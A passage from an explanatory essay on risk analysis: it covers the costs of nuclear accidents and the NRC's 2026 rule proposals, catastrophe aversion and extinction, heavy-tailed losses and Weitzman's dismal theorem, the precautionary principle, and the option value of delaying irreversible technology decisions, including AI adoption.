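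The officials who ordered the evacuation did not know how the accident would develop, however. For several days they feared that a pool holding more than 1,500 spent fuel rods had lost its water. Astral Codex Ten reports that the worst case, which the government kept secret until long afterwards, involved moving the 35 million people of greater Tokyo. On 16 March, observers in a military helicopter found that the rods were still under water. An early evacuation is easier to justify by that possible outcome than by the doses that people near the plant actually faced. Keeping people away for years is harder to justify on either ground. The Japanese government adopted a long-term clean-up goal of one millisievert a year, so some of the accident's cost came from caution about low doses.

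### What accidents have cost

*Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2017) measures past nuclear accidents by their cost in dollars, including property damage, emergency response, clean-up, evacuation, fines and legal claims, plus $6 million for each death. A companion paper from 2016 describes 216 events between 1952 and 2014, at fuel factories and waste sites as well as reactors. Of these, 104 cost at least $20 million. Using costs allowed the researchers to include many more events than they could have with the official international scale, which has ratings for only about half of their list.

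They found that the rate of accidents costing over $20 million fell substantially after Chernobyl and has been roughly stable since, at about 0.003 per reactor per year, or just over one a year worldwide. In an earlier version of the study, Wheatley and colleagues (2015) reported that the median cost of such accidents fell from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards. But the largest accidents did not become smaller. According to Hakner (2016), in *Risk of another Chernobyl or Fukushima type accident plausible, experts say*, a news article from Sovacool's university, Chernobyl cost $259 billion and Fukushima $166 billion. Together they cost about five times as much as all the other events combined.

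For accidents since 1980, the researchers fitted a formula:

chance that an accident costs more than x = (20 / x)^0.55

Here x is in millions of dollars, and the formula applies only to accidents costing more than $20 million. Each tenfold increase in cost makes an accident only about 3.5 times rarer. By this formula, 0.7 percent of these accidents would cost at least as much as Fukushima, which cost $166 billion. With 388 reactors and a rate of 0.003 accidents per reactor per year, one that costly would be expected about every 120 years, with an even chance of one within about 85 years. The researchers tried several models, so their published estimates of the time to an even chance range from 60 to 150 years. For an accident at least as costly as Three Mile Island, at $11 billion, the range is 10 to 20 years.

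Losses that follow this formula are so heavy-tailed that their average is infinite unless one assumes a maximum. When Wheatley and colleagues assumed that nothing could cost more than Fukushima, they estimated an average loss of $1.5 billion a year worldwide. Assuming a maximum ten times higher raised the average to $5.5 billion. These averages come to about 0.06 and 0.2 cents per kilowatt-hour of nuclear electricity, a small fraction of what electricity costs. But the estimate nearly quadrupled because of an assumption that no accident record could confirm, and a disaster near a large city could cost even more.

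Specialists in probabilistic risk assessment object that comparing their results with the accident record is unfair, since many assessments deliberately leave out external causes such as earthquakes and floods. These omissions explain the gap between prediction and experience, but they don't make the narrower assessments better estimates of the total risk. Others object that the industry learns from each accident, so past plants are a poor guide to present ones. After Three Mile Island, operators introduced full-scale control-room simulators and new emergency instructions. The study's data end in 2014, so they show little about how much the reforms after Fukushima have helped.

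The data are also uncertain. *Statistically assessing of the risks of commercial nuclear energy* (2016), a newsletter article from early that year, put the cost of a Chernobyl-type event at about $32 billion, an eighth of the figure Hakner gave later that year. LNT can account for differences this large. At $6 million a death, 4,000 deaths add $24 billion to Chernobyl's cost and 30,000 add $180 billion. The fitted formula hardly changed between versions because it is based on dozens of smaller accidents, but few accidents are large enough to test it for catastrophes. The newsletter article put the standard error of its forecasts at about 50 percent.

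They also claim that the largest accidents are "dragon kings", outliers larger than even the formula would predict, which would mean that accidents past a certain point tend to escalate uncontrollably. The evidence for this claim is weaker. For radiation releases, it comes from 15 events, four of them outliers. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) tested the claim again and reached the same conclusion, but noted that the shape of the data weakened the tests.

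Rose and Sweeting (2016) used a simpler method, counting core melts. They estimated a rate of one per 3,704 reactor-years, 2.7 times the NRC's benchmark, and found little or no sign of learning from experience. With 400 reactors, that rate would mean a melt about every nine years. The world's reactors have run for more than 6,000 reactor-years since Fukushima without another melt. If the estimate were right, a run that long without a melt would happen about one time in five. The estimated rate may be somewhat too high, but the record does not rule it out. Their count is also not fully independent of the cost study, because they drew partly on Sovacool's data.

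These figures give a rough idea of what accident precautions are worth. Suppose a containment building limits what would have been a Chernobyl to a Three Mile Island, saving about $250 billion. At one core melt in 10,000 reactor-years, the building is worth $25 million a year, or $1 billion over 40 years before discounting. This overstates its value, because the Soviet reactor burned in a way that American ones would not. But even at a quarter of that value, a containment building costing $200 million would pass the same kind of test that a $5 billion filter failed.

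### The accident rules in the 2026 proposals

The NRC's July 2026 proposal on radiation, best known for dropping ALARA, would also raise the dose limits for more likely reactor accidents. Before licensing a reactor, the NRC requires calculations of the dose that someone at the edge of the site would receive in various design-basis accidents. The limit for the most severe hypothetical accident is 25 rem (250 millisieverts). For more likely accidents, the agency has applied stricter limits of a quarter of that figure (6.3 rem) or a tenth (2.5 rem). The proposal would replace both with a single limit of 10 rem (100 millisieverts).

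Under LNT, a dose of 2.5 rem carries a 0.125 percent risk of fatal cancer, and 10 rem carries 0.5 percent. The change therefore allows four times the harm from accidents that formerly had the strictest limit. If such an accident happened once in 10,000 reactor-years, the extra risk to a person at the site boundary would be about four in ten million a year, well below the NRC's cancer objective. The calculated doses are also deliberately pessimistic. The NRC argues that its staff and the operators put a great deal of effort into meeting the old limits, and that plants sometimes need emergency licensing changes because equipment that the calculations depend on has broken.

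The NRC's other reason is that it thinks regulators have probably overestimated cancer risk below 10 rem. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the proposal, which keeps LNT and cites an analysis that puts any threshold at one rem or less. The NRC is also already using doubt about small doses to justify loosening a rule about accidents. That doubt is relevant, since accidents expose people to radiation too, but 10 rem is near the range where studies of bomb survivors and nuclear workers have detected extra cancers.

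The commission also proposed new rules on reactor licensing that day. According to Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026), they would change the requirements for emergency preparedness, the choice of sites and the definition of the accidents that a plant must plan for. They would also allow licence renewals of 40 years instead of 20. Nieh, the NRC's chairman, described these changes as "safety-focused regulatory flexibilities" meant to speed up new reactors. The case for them rests on better fuels and decades of operating experience, and does not depend on whether LNT is correct.

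The NRC could abolish ALARA and keep every accident limit, or relax the accident limits and keep ALARA. After Three Mile Island, it tightened its accident rules but did not substantially revise its dose standards until 1991. The 2026 radiation proposal likewise leaves the 25-rem accident limit unchanged. The two kinds of rule are now moving in the same direction mainly because the 2025 executive order covers both.

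That order also led the commission to narrow the work of the reactor safeguards committee, in a rule published on 17 November. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports that the committee will no longer automatically review licence renewals or regularly review the NRC's safety research. The rule takes effect in February 2027 unless significant objections arrive by 17 December. The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, supports the change, and concentrating on novel designs may well be a better use of the members' time.

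The narrower reviews are expected to save about $390,000 a year. The expected loss would exceed that saving if they raised the yearly chance of a Fukushima-sized accident in the United States by more than about one in 430,000, though faster licensing could bring benefits not counted in that figure. Nobody could detect such a small change in probability. When the NRC relaxes a limit on routine doses, it can estimate the extra deaths to within a factor of a few, but it has no comparable way to estimate the harm from a missed review.

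## Spread-out deaths, simultaneous deaths and heavy-tailed losses

Loosening a dose limit adds a few deaths that happen separately, while skipping an AI safety review slightly raises the chance of many deaths at once. Two premises of the case against low-dose caution, that harms are independent and that the possible loss is bounded, would fail for a technology that could harm everyone at once. People disagree about whether such a technology is worse than one that causes the same average number of deaths separately.

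### The same average in three patterns

Suppose a technology gives each of 300 million people a one-in-a-million risk of death every year. If the risks are independent, about 300 people die each year. The total typically differs from that average by about 17, the square root of 300, so a year with 400 deaths would almost never happen.

Now suppose the risk comes from a single cause that kills either everyone or no one. Each year there is a one-in-a-million chance that all 300 million people die, and otherwise nobody does. The average is still 300 deaths a year. Many hazards lie between these extremes, such as an accident that would kill one person in a thousand.

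| Pattern | Chance of deaths in a given year | Deaths if it happens | Average deaths a year | Typical deviation from the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent risks | Practically certain | About 300 | 300 | 17 |
| Accident that kills one person in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 300,000 | 300 | About 9,500 |
| Single cause that kills everyone | 1 in a million | 300 million | 300 | 300,000 |

In the middle row, the correlation between any two people's deaths is only 0.001, but it raises the typical deviation by a factor of more than 500 because so many pairs of people share it.

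Uncertainty about the size of a risk also acts like correlation between deaths, because an error in the estimate, such as the slope used for radiation, applies to everyone exposed. If the risk to each of 300 million people is equally likely to be zero or two in a million, either nobody will die or about 600 people will, even if the deaths are independent at any given level of risk.

### Whether simultaneous deaths are worse

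There is a good case for counting only expected deaths. Each person's chance of dying is the same in all three rows, so nobody would be safer in one than in another. Suppose a government can spend a billion dollars either on preventing 100 scattered deaths a year or on removing a risk of catastrophe that averages 60 deaths a year. If it removes the catastrophe risk, 40 more people die in an average year, and every resident faces a higher risk than necessary.

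Even if this argument is right, a disaster can do more damage than its death toll suggests. An accident that kills 300,000 people in one region would also destroy hospitals, employers and local government, and the evacuations around Chernobyl and Fukushima did great harm to people who received little radiation. An analyst can add these losses to the total without giving each death extra weight. Separate deaths can also be worse in some respects, since they leave more people bereaved than the deaths of whole families together.

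In *Equity and Public Risk*, Keeney (1980) showed that people who prefer to share risks equally and judge outcomes by the number of deaths must be willing to gamble with that number. This willingness conflicts with a special aversion to catastrophes.

A version with two people shows why. In one option, Ann dies for certain and Bob is safe. In the other, each independently has a 50 percent chance of dying, so there is a 25 percent chance of no deaths, a 50 percent chance of one and a 25 percent chance of two. Both options average one death. Someone who wants equal risks prefers the second option. Half the time, that option also results in one death, so the preference must come from the other half, when zero and two deaths are equally likely. They therefore prefer an even gamble between zero and two deaths to one certain death. Someone averse to catastrophes prefers the certain death, because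 they count the second death as worse than the first.

By this reasoning, the person who wants equal risks would prefer the table's one-in-a-million chance of losing everyone to 300 deaths a year. That seems a reason to doubt that only the number of deaths matters. Ann's certain death is unfair partly because someone singled her out, and a count of deaths omits this. In *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks*, Keeney and Winkler (1985) separated the fairness of the process from the fairness of the resulting deaths, so that an analyst can include both. All three rows of the table are equally fair in process, so the only remaining choice is between steady deaths and a rare disaster.

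Survey results conflict on whether people are averse to catastrophe. Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott (1982) offered people a choice between one certain but unidentified death in a group and an independent risk for everyone with the same average number of deaths. A majority showed aversion to catastrophe rather than a preference for equal risks, at least for the kind of choice tested. But Jones-Lee and Loomes (1995) found little sign that people thought deaths in one large London Underground accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents. Answers about a few dozen deaths are weak evidence of what people think about 300 million.

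### Official limits on accidents with many deaths

Some regulators have built an aversion to large accidents into their criteria. They plot the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least N people against N, and draw a line that a plant should stay below. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, Britain's Health and Safety Executive (2001) proposed one point for such a line, treating an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its expected frequency is above one in 5,000 a year. British analysts commonly extend this point into a line by requiring accidents that kill ten times as many people to be ten times as rare. The traditional Dutch guideline for hazardous plants is steeper and requires them to be a hundred times as rare.

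| Deaths in one accident | British limit, extended from 50 deaths | Dutch guideline |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in 100,000 a year |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in 10 million a year |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 a year | 1 in a billion a year |

The British line is roughly neutral about accident size, because multiplying the deaths by the frequency gives the same result in each row. The Dutch guideline in effect treats an accident with ten times the deaths as a hundred times as bad, so each death in it counts ten times as much. Extended to 300 million deaths, the guideline would allow a chance of at most about one in 10^20 a year, which no safety analysis could demonstrate. It was written with chemical plants in mind, and local authorities could exceed it if they gave reasons.

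Both countries also limit the risk to each individual, but such a limit applies equally to all three rows of the earlier table. Britain regards a risk of less than one in a million a year as broadly acceptable, so a technology with a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing everyone could be at the edge of acceptability by that test alone.

The choice between these measures is partly political. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who pioneered risk analysis. Starr thought that democracies combine concern for the individual with concern for society, while autocracies and armies give too much weight to society. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies are moving in the autocratic direction, using an arms race and speculative existential risks to justify thresholds that nobody elected them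 to set. They have a point about who should decide. But Britain and the Netherlands, both democracies, adopted limits on large accidents, so special concern about catastrophe is not necessarily autocratic.

### Why extinction is different

A disaster that killed 300 million people would be the worst in history, but about 96 percent of humanity would survive it. The world's population has been growing by roughly 70 million a year, so at that rate it would return to its previous size within five years. The survivors could also investigate what happened and change their rules, whereas extinction would rule out both recovery and learning.

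In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) compared peace, a war that kills 99 percent of people and a war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see the greater difference between peace and the 99 percent war. But he thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because the survivors of the 99 percent war could rebuild and have descendants for a very long time.

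The size of this difference depends on whether people who would never be born count. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction means about 8,000 expected deaths among people now alive. If humanity would otherwise last another million years, with 100 million births a year, extinction would prevent 100 trillion births, and a one-in-a-million chance of it would mean an expected loss of 100 million lives. Many philosophers reject this calculation on the grounds that someone who is never born is not harmed. They can still regard extinction as worse than 8 billion separate deaths, since it would also end every institution and project that people expected to outlive them.

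Public opinion depends on how the question is asked. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked people to compare no catastrophe, one that kills 80 percent of humanity and one that kills everyone. Fewer than a quarter thought the step from 80 percent to everyone was worse than the step from no catastrophe to 80 percent. When the researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, about half thought so, and when they said that humanity would otherwise have a very good future, about three-quarters did.

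Someone who counts only expected deaths can therefore treat the three rows of the earlier table as equal and still make an exception for extinction, because a death count leaves out most of what extinction would destroy. Giving a lot of extra weight to accidents that kill hundreds of people instead of tens is much harder to justify.

### When the average is no guide

In the 300-million example, everyone knows the average. In practice analysts often estimate it from past losses, and this works badly when losses are heavy-tailed. The Pareto distribution, named after an economist who studied incomes, is the standard example. If the smallest possible loss is 1, then

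chance that a loss exceeds x = 1 / x^a

A smaller value of *a* means a heavier tail. The formula for the cost of reactor accidents had this form, with *a* equal to 0.55.

When a is greater than 1, the average loss is a / (a − 1), which is the minimum loss of 1 plus the area under the curve beyond it, 1 / (a − 1). When a is 1 or less, that area is infinite, and so is the average loss.

| Value of a | Chance of a loss above 1,000 | Average loss | Share of the average due to losses above 1,000 |
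|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in a million | 2 | 0.1 percent |
| 1.1 | 1 in 2,000 | 11 | 50 percent |
| 1 or less | At least 1 in 1,000 | Infinite | – |

Suppose a equals 1.1 and an insurer has records of 100 losses. There is a 95 percent chance that none of them exceeds 1,000, even though losses above 1,000 account for half the true average. A typical record would show an average of about 5, less than half the true one, so the insurer could charge far too little even if it had recorded every loss correctly. If the next loss were 10,000, the recorded average would jump to about 104.

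Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, contrast body weight with wealth. Nobody weighs as much as ten average adults, so one more person hardly changes the average weight of a large crowd. But a single person can be richer than the poorest two billion people combined.

Heavy tails often arise because harms are linked. Many independent shocks tend to cancel out, whereas linked shocks can reinforce each other. Taleb and colleagues use the financial crash of 2008 as an example. Economic data since the 1980s looked so calm that economists called the period "the great moderation", but the danger was growing in those same years as banks became more dependent on one another.

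### The dismal theorem

Ignorance about a risk can itself make the tail heavier. The economist Martin Weitzman developed this idea for climate change. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, called his result the dismal theorem. Its main steps are:

1. An extra unit of consumption is worth more to people who have less. Economists often assume that if consumption falls to a fraction C of today's level, the value of an extra unit rises to 1/C². At half of today's level it is worth four times as much, and at a hundredth 10,000 times as much.
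2. Nobody knows how far consumption will fall. It is convenient to measure the fall by a number y, where consumption ends up at e^(−y) of today's level. The value of an extra unit is then e^(2y), which grows exponentially with y.
3. If forecasters knew exactly how widely y varies, and it followed a bell curve, very large falls would become unlikely faster than e^(2y) grows. The average value of an extra unit would be finite.
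4. In fact they have to estimate the spread from limited data. When they average over all the spreads that the data allow, they get a curve whose tail shrinks only as a power of y, such as 1/y^10. More evidence makes the power higher.
5. The exponential e^(2y) eventually outgrows any power of y. The average value of an extra unit of future consumption is therefore infinite, and society should apparently give up almost everything to make the future slightly safer.

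With less evidence, the problem starts at smaller losses. If there is enough evidence for the tail to shrink as 1/y^10, the product of probability and value falls until consumption is below 1 percent of today's level, then starts to rise. If there is so little evidence that the tail shrinks as 1/y^4, the product starts to rise when consumption is still about 14 percent of today's. Poor evidence therefore extends the problem from losses that hardly anyone would survive to losses that many people would.

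Weitzman did not take the infinity literally. He set a lower limit on consumption, below which people die, and linked it to the value of a statistical life or, for a global catastrophe, to something like the value of civilization. This makes the average finite, but it grows without limit as that value rises. In his example, there is a 0.5 percent chance of a catastrophe that ends all life, and civilization is worth 1,000 times yearly consumption per person. Society should then give up about 83 percent of its consumption to avoid the catastrophe. With a value of 100 times consumption, roughly the usual figure for one person's life, the formula gives 33 percent. The answer depends mostly on the value of civilization, which nobody knows how to measure.

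The theorem has little force when the possible damage is limited in advance. Weitzman says that a heavy tail matters much less if a risk affects only a small part of what society has. Radiation from routine operation is such a risk. Weitzman also lists half a dozen possible catastrophes besides climate change that might deserve a similar analysis, including pandemics and "runaway computer systems".

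The economist William Nordhaus, who built one of the main models of climate policy, objected that the theorem needs unusual assumptions. His paper *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) shows that the expected loss becomes infinite only if the tail is very heavy or people are very averse to risk. It also illustrates the assumption about value with an asteroid that would reduce consumption to zero unless society spent $10 trillion to deflect it. Under the theorem's standard formula, society should spend the money even if the chance of a collision is one in 10^1,000,000. In practice, societies accept tiny risks of total loss when avoiding them would be ruinous.

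Nordhaus adds that the theorem measures how bad a situation is, but not how much a policy would improve it, which is what a decision depends on. If nothing could stop the worst asteroids, the damage they might do should not affect how much is spent on defence. He also examined historical collapses in consumption and found that their tail was not heavy enough to produce the theorem's result. This evidence is weaker for extinction, because any country that kept economic statistics through a collapse must have had survivors.

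In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, Pindyck (2010) puts a ceiling on the value of an extra unit of consumption. He compares two forecasts that both give about a 10 percent chance of more than 4.5°C of warming. The chance of more than 10°C is 0.7 percent in the thin-tailed forecast and 4 percent in the heavy-tailed one. In his simple model, consumption falls to 1 / (1 + warming in °C) of its level without warming, so 10°C of warming cuts consumption by 91 percent.

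His formulas give the average value of an extra unit of consumption under each forecast. A value of 1 would mean no expected warming.

| Warming at which the value stops rising | Consumption lost by then | Thin tail | Heavy tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5°C | 83 percent | 10.4 | 7.9 |
| 15°C | 94 percent | 13.0 | 17.0 |
| 100°C | 99 percent | 13.0 | 63 |
| Never | – | 13 | Infinite |

With a low ceiling, the thin-tailed forecast justifies more spending because it makes moderate warming more likely. Pindyck concludes that the whole distribution matters and that policymakers learn little from knowing only whether its tail is heavy. But the last column also supports Weitzman, because raising the ceiling from 15°C to 100°C makes the heavy-tailed answer nearly four times as large and barely changes the thin-tailed one. Someone who regards the worst case as extinction and counts future generations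 has reason to choose a very high ceiling.

Pindyck has another objection, which applies whatever ceiling is chosen. A society facing twelve possible catastrophes can't spend 10 percent of its income on each, since that adds up to 120 percent. Special treatment for one catastrophe therefore has to take account of the others, which may include nuclear terrorism and engineered viruses. He still thinks people should reduce a near-existential threat if they can and if it is not too improbable, an argument that doesn't depend on infinite values.

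### Ruin

A risk that seems acceptable once may be unacceptable if people keep taking it. If an activity has a 1 percent chance of ruin each month, the chance of ruin is 11 percent within a year and 70 percent within ten years. The chance of avoiding ruin for n months is 0.99ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows.

The possibility of ruin can also make the average outcome very different from the likely one. Suppose an investment grows by 5 percent a month but has a 1 percent chance each month of becoming worthless. After ten years, its average value is about 104 times the original stake, but there is a 70 percent chance that it is worth nothing. If a thousand people each make such an investment independently, about 300 of them become very rich and could compensate the rest. If all thousand own shares in a single investment, there is a 70 percent chance that everyone loses their stake and nobody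 can compensate the others. The average is therefore a sensible guide when the risks are independent but a poor one when everyone shares the same risk.

Taleb and colleagues base a version of the precautionary principle on this reasoning. They treat ruin as an infinite harm because it lasts forever, so no finite benefit can outweigh even a tiny chance of it. They conclude that anyone proposing an activity that might ruin the whole system should show with near certainty that it is safe. Where harm is local and recoverable, they recommend ordinary cost-benefit analysis, and they warn that extreme precaution in these cases usually does more harm than good. Critics of low-dose radiation rules make much the same complaint.

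They class nuclear power as a local risk. Meltdowns and waste can do great damage, but specialists have studied these risks extensively, and the damage from any one plant would fall far short of global, so decisions about nuclear power can weigh costs against benefits. But they would apply the precautionary principle to nuclear energy "in large quantities", because of risks that nobody has foreseen, and they don't say how much is too much. Judging by the accidents so far, the risk still seems to be local in a world with several hundred reactors, since even the evacuation of Tokyo would have been a national disaster, not a global one.

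Their general view of harm also conflicts with LNT. They argue that small shocks must do less than proportional harm to anything that has survived for long. A coffee cup, for example, survives thousands of slight tremors but breaks in one earthquake. They extend this argument to doses of chemicals. But it is a general argument about fragile things, and the studies of nuclear workers, which found no such tolerance, are better evidence about radiation.

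They class the risk from genetically modified crops as systemic because the plants can breed with wild relatives and spread beyond anyone's control, and because a few varieties cover enormous areas. By 2014 almost 90 percent of American maize was genetically modified, and maize products are in much of what people eat. They say traditional breeding is safer because it proceeds slowly and locally, so harmful varieties die out before they spread.

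Weitzman reached the opposite conclusion about the same crops. He argued that countless mutations have already occurred in nature and that plants bred for human purposes are unlikely to compete well in the wild. He judged a disaster from these crops extremely unlikely, and less likely than a climate disaster, which he judged very unlikely. Both sides cite evolution and agree that ignorance about a possible global disaster is a reason for caution, but they disagree about how much biologists know.

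The neurologist Steven Novella made further objections in *Nassim Taleb, The Precautionary Principle, and GMOs* (2014), a blog post for The NESS, a sceptics' society. He thinks the harm from modified crops would probably be local and finite, as with invasive species, where the ecosystem reaches a new balance. He also objects that the argument ignores the alternatives, since farmers without these crops might need more land and pesticide.

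Commercial planting of genetically modified crops began in 1996, and no global disaster has followed. Taleb and colleagues compare this evidence to surviving a round of Russian roulette. The comparison is partly fair, because thirty safe years alone rule out only a yearly risk above about 10 percent. Confidence that the risk is far smaller has to come from knowledge of how the plants behave.

Novella also disputes the claim that no benefit can justify any chance of ruin. He would run an experiment that could provide cheap, clean fusion power but had a one-in-a-trillion chance of destroying the Earth. That chance amounts to less than a hundredth of an expected death among people now alive. Counting the 100 trillion future people in the earlier calculation raises the figure to about 100 expected deaths, far fewer than clean power would prevent by replacing coal.

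The repetition argument doesn't rule out his experiment either, because nobody has to repeat it. Ruin is certain only if people keep taking the risk and it doesn't shrink quickly enough. If a 1 percent monthly risk halved every year, the chance of ruin would never exceed about 21 percent, however long the activity continued. A 21 percent chance of ruin is enormous for a whole society, but unlike certain ruin, it can be compared with the risk of doing without the activity. If abundant fusion power reduced the chance of some other global catastrophe by more than one in a trillion, refusing the experiment would make ruin more likely.

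## Irreversible harm and the value of waiting to learn

The case against low-dose caution relies on regulators being able to correct their mistakes in time, which they could not do if a mistake led to ruin. Whether the same holds for AI depends on what people could still undo after a bad decision, and on how they would discover that it was bad.

### Losses to a person and losses to a society

A fatal cancer is irreversible for the person who dies of it. If that were enough to justify extreme caution, we would have to rule out cars and surgery as well as reactors. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, observes that any loss is in some sense irreversible, because time runs in one direction, so the word needs a definition before it can guide policy. He considers defining an irreversible step as one that removes choices people may want later, or as one that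 destroys something irreplaceable.

A death from cancer is an irreplaceable loss, but it leaves society's choices intact. If the NRC allowed larger radioactive releases and some people died as a result, a later commission would still have the same options. Some of the contamination would also decay quickly. Radioactive iodine has a half-life of eight days, although caesium-137 has a half-life of 30 years.

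A society loses the ability to correct itself when the harm continues after everyone has stopped the activity that caused it, or when the harm disables the people who would have stopped it. Most harms fall between fully reversible and fully irreversible. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a forum post, treats reversibility as a matter of degree that depends on how far the effects would fade on their own and how far people could reverse them if they tried.

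### A two-period example

In the 1970s, economists worked out how irreversibility should change an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered the development of a natural area when nobody yet knows how much people will value it later. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, used the example of a ring road around Paris that might run through public forests. All three economists concluded that planners who plan as if the average outcome were certain will take irreversible steps too often, even if they don't mind risk.

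Suppose a government is deciding whether to allow a new technology over two periods of a few years each. Using the technology earns $10 billion in each period. There is a 10 percent chance that it is dangerous, in which case using it at all causes a single loss of $150 billion. Deploying it now has an expected value of $20 billion minus 10 percent of $150 billion, or $5 billion. An analyst who assumes that the government must decide now or never would approve it.

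Now suppose that research during the first period will show whether the technology is dangerous, even if nobody uses it. A government that waits gives up the first period's benefit of 10. It then deploys the technology only if it is safe, which has a 90 percent chance, so waiting has an expected value of 9.

If the government can discover the danger only by deploying the technology, it learns nothing by waiting. Using the technology in the one remaining period would bring a benefit of 10 and an expected loss of 15, so the government would never approve it, and waiting is worth 0.

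In the last version, the government can withdraw the technology after a first loss of 15 and avoid the rest. The first period is worth 8.5 (10 minus 1.5). The second is worth 9, because the government continues only if no harm has appeared.

| Situation | Value of deploying now | Value of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can undo deployment, and waiting reveals the danger | 5 | 9 | Wait |
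| Nobody can undo deployment, and only deployment reveals the danger | 5 | 0 | Deploy |
| The government can undo deployment after a first loss of 15 | 17.5 | 9 at most | Deploy |

Economists call the option value of waiting "quasi-option value", which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. In the example, when waiting reveals the danger, this value is 9, the difference between waiting with research and waiting without it. But waiting is worth only 4 more than deploying. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, trace a dispute among economists to a confusion between these two quantities. Quasi-option value is never negative, but waiting can still be the wrong choice. If the chance of danger were 1 percent, deploying now would be worth 18.5 and waiting 9.9.

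With these payoffs, waiting is better if the chance of danger is above about 7 percent. Above 13 percent, deploying now loses money on average, so even the now-or-never analyst would refuse. The option value therefore changes the immediate decision only between 7 and 13 percent. Above that range it still matters, because the analyst would reject the technology for good, while a government waiting for evidence might later approve it.

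The research also has to be reliable. Suppose it never raises a false alarm but sometimes misses a dangerous technology. Waiting is then better than deploying immediately only if the research would detect more than 71 percent of dangerous technologies. If it would detect fewer than 36 percent, the government should not deploy even after a reassuring result, so waiting gains nothing.

Buying time to learn is not a reason for strict limits on low doses of radiation, though there may be other reasons. No feasible study could detect the cancers from one millisievert, so a regulator who delays a decision about such doses will probably know no more afterward.

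### Costs of waiting that the example leaves out

Precautions can be as hard to undo as the harm they prevent. The OECD gives the example of equipment that has only one purpose, such as a fishing fleet, whose owners can't recover their money if the investment proves unnecessary. *Learning and Stock Effects in Environmental Regulation* (Kolstad, 1996) applies this point to climate policy. Greenhouse gases stay in the air for a long time, which favours cutting emissions early, but the money spent on cutting them can't be recovered. The prospect of learning more about warming can therefore be a reason to spend less on controls now.

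Rules can also be hard to undo, as the slow revision of the radiation standards shows. In the example, waiting is worth 9 only if the government lifts the ban once the technology proves safe. If a temporary ban has a 44 percent chance of becoming permanent, waiting is worth only about 5, the same as deploying now. Deaths for lack of a medicine during the delay are also irreversible, although the example counts them in the 10 that the government gives up.

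The prospect of learning more can also justify less caution today. Suppose a traveller has three days of desert ahead and may find a well on the last day. If she won't know until she gets there, she has to ration her water on both of the first two days. If a scout will report back after the first day, she can drink a little more on that day, because she can still cut back on the second if there is no well.

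*Scientific Progress and Irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) models this effect for a product that people enjoy but whose accumulated damage is uncertain. In the model, the prospect of better science can justify more or less restraint now, depending on how quickly an extra unit of consumption loses value as people get richer. Weitzman's argument assumes that an extra unit is worth four times as much to someone who consumes half as much. Under that assumption, the prospect of better science justifies less restraint now.

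This result assumes that people can adjust freely after the news arrives, which irreversibility makes harder. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, a paper from the research institute Resources for the Future, concludes that the case for keeping options open holds more widely than economists had recognised, but that it fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another. None of this affects the comparison of 9 with 5, because that example simply adds up money, but it matters for losses large enough to make a whole society much poorer.

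### Slow adoption when time reveals the danger

Economists have since applied these ideas to AI, with conflicting results. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may have a hidden flaw that would eventually cause a "disaster", such as AI-aided cyberattacks that disrupt production or disinformation that damages democracy. After a disaster, every sector tries to switch back, but some cannot. They suggest schools as an example, because it may be impossible to stop students using chatbots even if it becomes clear that chatbots reduce learning.

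A sector should adopt the new technology when

extra output this year > chance that disaster strikes this year × chance of being stuck × value of everything lost afterwards

In their illustration, there is a 20 percent chance that the flaw exists. If it does, disaster arrives after 20 years on average, which is about a 5 percent chance each year. Half of the sectors using the technology are then stuck with it. At the start, multiplying these figures gives 20 percent × 5 percent × 50 percent, or 0.5 percent a year.

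In the illustration, the safest sector would suffer damage equal to its whole output, so a stuck sector would in effect lose everything the old technology would have produced. If the old technology grows at 2 percent and the discount rate is 4 percent, that loss is worth 50 years of output. Multiplying by 0.5 percent gives 25 percent, so AI has to be 25 percent more productive than the old technology before even the safest sector should use it. The two technologies start out equally productive.

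Adoption gradually becomes worthwhile because AI improves and each year without a disaster makes the flaw less likely. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the flaw exists falls from 20 percent to about 8 percent after 20 such years, and to about 3 percent after 40. If AI output grows at 2.6 percent a year, the formula implies that the safest sector adopts after about 18 years. Acemoglu and Lensman find that it takes about 40 years for every sector to adopt.

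If AI grows faster, at 3.8 percent a year, full adoption should take almost 60 years. This is the researchers' most surprising result, and it comes from their assumption that damage grows along with the technology and never ends. At a 4 percent discount rate, a permanent loss that grows at 2.6 percent a year is worth about 71 times its first-year value, while one that grows at 3.8 percent is worth 500 times. In sectors where damage would be several times output, the larger multiplier outweighs the faster gains. The safest sector should adopt sooner under fast growth, after about nine years, because damage there would only cancel output. When the researchers assume damage well below output, faster growth favours faster adoption.

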